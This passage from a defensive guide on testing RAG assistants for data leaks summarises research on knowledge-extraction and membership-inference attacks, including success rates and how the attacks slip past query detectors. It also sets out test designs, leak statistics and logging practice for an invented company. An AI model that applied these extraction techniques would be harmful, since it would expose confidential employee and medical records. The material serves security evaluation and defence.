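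Wang and colleagues report that the IKEA attack extracted more than 91 per cent of text chunks. This seems to be a percentage of the maximum number of chunks its questions could retrieve, as in *LeakDojo*, and not of the whole collection. The attack used 256 questions. If the model received four chunks for each, the attack could have revealed at most 1,024 documents, or less than 1 per cent of the 112,000 in the medical collection.

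Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, measured how much of a document store an attack could reach. Their attack also asks ordinary-looking questions, but it keeps a map of the people, things and relationships it has learned about and asks about the gaps. They tested it on samples of 1,000 documents from four medical and scientific collections, using 1,000 questions and retrieving ten documents for each. Averaged over four models, the attack reached 66.8 per cent of the documents, compared with 46.1 per cent for IKEA and 9.6 per cent for RAG-Thief. On GPT-4o-mini, which has built-in safeguards, RAG-Thief got nothing, while the new attack reached between 46.5 and 79.9 per cent.

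An attacker can reach a document without recovering all of its text. Yao and colleagues built a copy of the assistant from the stolen answers, and it could answer only 38 to 53 per cent of the test questions. Much of the detail was missing, though the loss was still serious.

The number of questions also limits how much of the store a test can reach. Yao and colleagues' 1,000 questions could return up to 10,000 results, ten times the number of items in their store. At the invented company, where each question retrieves five chunks, 1,000 questions could reach at most half of the 10,000 chunks. If no result were repeated, 100 questions could retrieve all 500 of the clerk's chunks.

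The newest attack, from *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, 2026), rewords its questions by a fixed procedure, so it needs no language model to write them. It reached extraction rates of 50.7 to 96.3 per cent against systems with active defences and outperformed the other attacks on four of the five systems. It needed up to 6.77 times fewer questions than earlier methods to extract half of a store.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, tested four defences against six attacks. Blocking suspicious questions stopped most attacks, but not the IKEA attack. Requiring a high similarity between question and chunk stopped nearly all of them, but the search then missed much of what legitimate users needed. Telling the model to summarise worked well against copying, cutting one attack's copying score from 100 to about 4 on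 Vietnamese medical questions. They conclude that no single defence gives complete protection.

The attackers in these tests could search the whole store, but the payroll clerk should be able to reach only 500 chunks, however clever the questions. The company should run the extraction test from the clerk's account and count how many of those 500 chunks the answers reveal. This count shows how quickly a dishonest clerk, or someone with a stolen login, could copy the files. The company should also check whether the answers reveal anything outside the 500 chunks, which would be a violation.

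### Whether a record is in the store

Membership inference means finding out only whether a particular document is in the collection. For example, a colleague who has a draft of a disciplinary letter might want to know whether HR filed it. Confirming that it was filed could reveal that the case went ahead.

In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025) tested whether a system held a particular document by asking 30 natural questions that it could answer only if it did. The attack cost less than two cents per document. In *Five Queries Are Enough*, Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut the number of questions to five by asking broader ones and checking whether the document supported each statement in the answers. The attacker needs a copy of the document but no special access to the system.

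Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that an attack gives a higher score to a random document in the store than to a random one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Nguyen and colleagues reached up to 0.991 on three public collections, compared with 0.915 for the method of Naseh and colleagues. With the model Phi-4, the AUC stayed around 0.90 when they added common defences, including noise. A GPT-4 detector caught about 6 per cent of the attack questions. Another detector caught more but also flagged up to 88.1 per cent of harmless questions.

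An attack can have high accuracy and still leave the attacker unsure whether a particular document is in the store. *BudgetLeak* (2025) compared several attack methods on medical conversations. The last column shows how many documents in the store each attack found when it could wrongly flag only one in 1,000 documents from outside the store.

| Attack | AUC | Accuracy | Found at the strict limit |
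|---|---|---|---|
| S²MIA (one version) | 0.712 | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| MBA | 0.789 | 76.3% | 4.0% |
| Naseh and colleagues | 0.851 | 76.3% | 6.5% |
| BudgetLeak | 0.868 | 79.5% | 13.4% |

Suppose someone tests 1,000 letters, ten of which are in the store, using an attack that is right 80 per cent of the time for both stored and unstored letters. It finds eight of the ten but wrongly flags 198 others. For a single letter that the colleague already suspects HR has filed, 80 per cent accuracy is much more revealing. The company should therefore ask for both the attack's accuracy and the share of stored letters it finds under a strict limit on false positives.

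Permission filters should defeat this attack when the person asking isn't allowed to read the record. To check, the company could write 200 similar disciplinary letters, put 100 in the index and run the attack from the clerk's account, which has no permission to read any of them, to guess which ones are indexed. If the filters work, about half the guesses should be right, though the share would usually vary between 43 and 57 per cent by chance. A clearly higher share would mean that information about the hidden letters is still leaking, perhaps through a ranking, an error message or a shared cache.

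### Caches and logs

To test the cache, the HR adviser asks a question and the clerk then asks it too, first in the same words and then in different ones. The tester checks whether the clerk receives any part of the adviser's answer. The tester should also run the test with the clerk asking first, because an adviser who gets the clerk's stored answer may miss information they need.

The tester should also search for the names from the dummy records wherever a prompt or answer might be stored, including application logs, error reports, conversation histories, performance-monitoring tools and exported test results. The names should appear only where the company has decided to keep full text. The company usually cannot search the model provider's logs itself, so if the provider keeps prompts, the company should ask how long it keeps them and who can read them.

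### What a test with no leaks proves

Suppose the company runs 300 independent tests, chosen at random from the questions staff will ask, and finds no leaks. If the true leakage rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the tests have not ruled out at 95 per cent confidence:

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

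The true leak rate could therefore still be about 1 per cent, which is about two leaks a day at 200 questions a day. The highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, if none of them leaked. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a leak.

The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 tests are ten questions with 30 wordings each, the company may learn little more than it would from ten tests, and ten tests without a leak rule out only leak rates above about 26 per cent. Spreading 300 tests over 24 roles leaves about 12 for each, and 12 tests without a leak rule out only leak rates above about 22 per cent for that role.

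Attackers choose their questions deliberately. If only one wording in 1,000 leaks, a random set of 300 would miss it about 74 per cent of the time, but an attacker who found it could use it repeatedly. The 1 per cent limit applies to ordinary use and does not measure how often a determined person would succeed. The company needs a separate test in which skilled people try to break the system, adjusting their approach as they see its answers. It should report how many questions they needed and what they obtained.

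Research evaluations have the same gap. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 64 attack papers studied attacks aimed at many unknown questions or records, such as attempts to recover a whole store. Only one of 15 evaluation papers focused on attacks of that kind.

### How thoroughly researchers have tested each safeguard

Bodea and colleagues gave each safeguard a maturity score. For every paper that proposed it, they asked whether the code was available, whether the tests used more than one dataset, and whether the paper discussed the cost of running the safeguard. The maturity score is the average of the three shares:

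maturity = ⅓ × (share with code + share with several datasets + share that discuss cost)

Each safeguard also has a relevance score, which measures how much attention it has received. A paper counts 2 if it implements the safeguard or gives it a section, 1 if it discusses the safeguard, and 0.5 if it only mentions it. The totals are then scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Safeguard | Papers | "Yes" answers | Maturity | Relevance |
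|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 8 | 4 of 24 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Encryption | 3 | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Anonymising source documents | 10 | 7 of 30 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Guardrails on answers | 4 | 5 of 12 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

The scores and the numbers of papers are from the review's table. The numbers of "yes" answers follow from them; for example, 4 ÷ 24 is 0.17. With so few papers, adding one that has code and several datasets could change a score noticeably.

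The scores are best read as a warning that researchers often discuss access control and anonymisation in RAG but seldom test them in a way others can repeat. A low score does not mean that a safeguard is weak. Access control scores lowest, although it is the only one of the four that can keep a forbidden chunk away from the model for a given person. Companies have used it for decades in other systems, but the score covers only papers about privacy in RAG that Bodea and colleagues had found by July 2025. Elsewhere in the table, one defence against prompt theft has the top score of 1.00 based on a single paper.

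The review also found no study of how anonymisation and access control affect each other. This matters because both might fail on the same records. Suppose a permission filter wrongly admits 1 per cent of chunks and masking misses 20 per cent of sensitive details. If the failures were unrelated, about 0.2 per cent of chunks would get past both. But a badly scanned letter might lack a permission label and also be hard for the masking software to read, so the two safeguards could fail together much more often.

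Later work has begun to combine defences, but not permissions with masking. Wang and colleagues' three filters all act on the question. Qi and colleagues cover several stages of the pipeline but leave coordinating defences across stages to future research. The company can fill part of this gap by running the same tests on four versions of its system: with neither safeguard, with permissions only, with masking only, and with both. This would also show whether masking makes the search worse for people permitted to read the records.

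### Watching the system after launch

Tests show only how the system behaved on the day they were run, so the company should repeat them whenever it changes the model, the embedding model, the standing instructions or the permission software, and at regular intervals in between. The *LeakDojo* results are a good reason to retest after the provider updates the model, too.

For each question, a useful log records:

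- the user, their role at that moment and the time
- the identifiers of the retrieved chunks and the version of the permissions that admitted them
- how many chunks the final permission check removed
- whether the answer check masked or blocked anything
- the model's version and where the answer went

With these entries, the company can work out who received information from a wrongly labelled file, even if it discovers the mistake months later. A sudden rise in chunks removed by the final check may mean that the index has stopped receiving permission changes.

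Slow extraction is harder to detect. Wang and colleagues tested two detectors, one trained on sequences of questions and the other on the questions' meaning. Both caught nearly all questions from two older attacks. When the detectors wrongly flagged 10 per cent of normal use, the first caught 24 per cent of the questions from the IKEA attack and the second caught 11 per cent. When they wrongly flagged only 1 per cent, the first caught 3 per cent and the second caught none.

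Counting the different chunks that each account retrieves may work better, because an extraction attack has to keep finding new ones however ordinary its questions look. If a payroll clerk normally retrieves 40 different chunks in a week and one account suddenly reaches 300, someone should investigate. An annual pay review could produce the same pattern, so a high count doesn't prove an attack. A patient attacker could also avoid detection by staying below any limit or using several accounts.

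The log can become a second confidential store. If it keeps full prompts, 200 questions a day add 1,000 copies of chunks, so after ten days the log holds as many copies as the store has chunks, though many are repeats. The copies usually lose their access control lists, so developers or support staff who cannot open a disciplinary letter may be able to read its text in the log. The record of what each employee asked is sensitive too. The millions of chat messages exposed at McKinsey show how large such a collection can become.

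Most monitoring needs only identifiers and counts, so the company can leave the text out of the ordinary log. To investigate, it can look up a chunk in the store under the chunk's current permissions. If it needs the exact prompt for some incidents, it can keep full text in a separate encrypted log for a short period, perhaps 30 days, and record everyone who opens that log. When it deletes an employee's records from the store, it must also delete the copies in that log.
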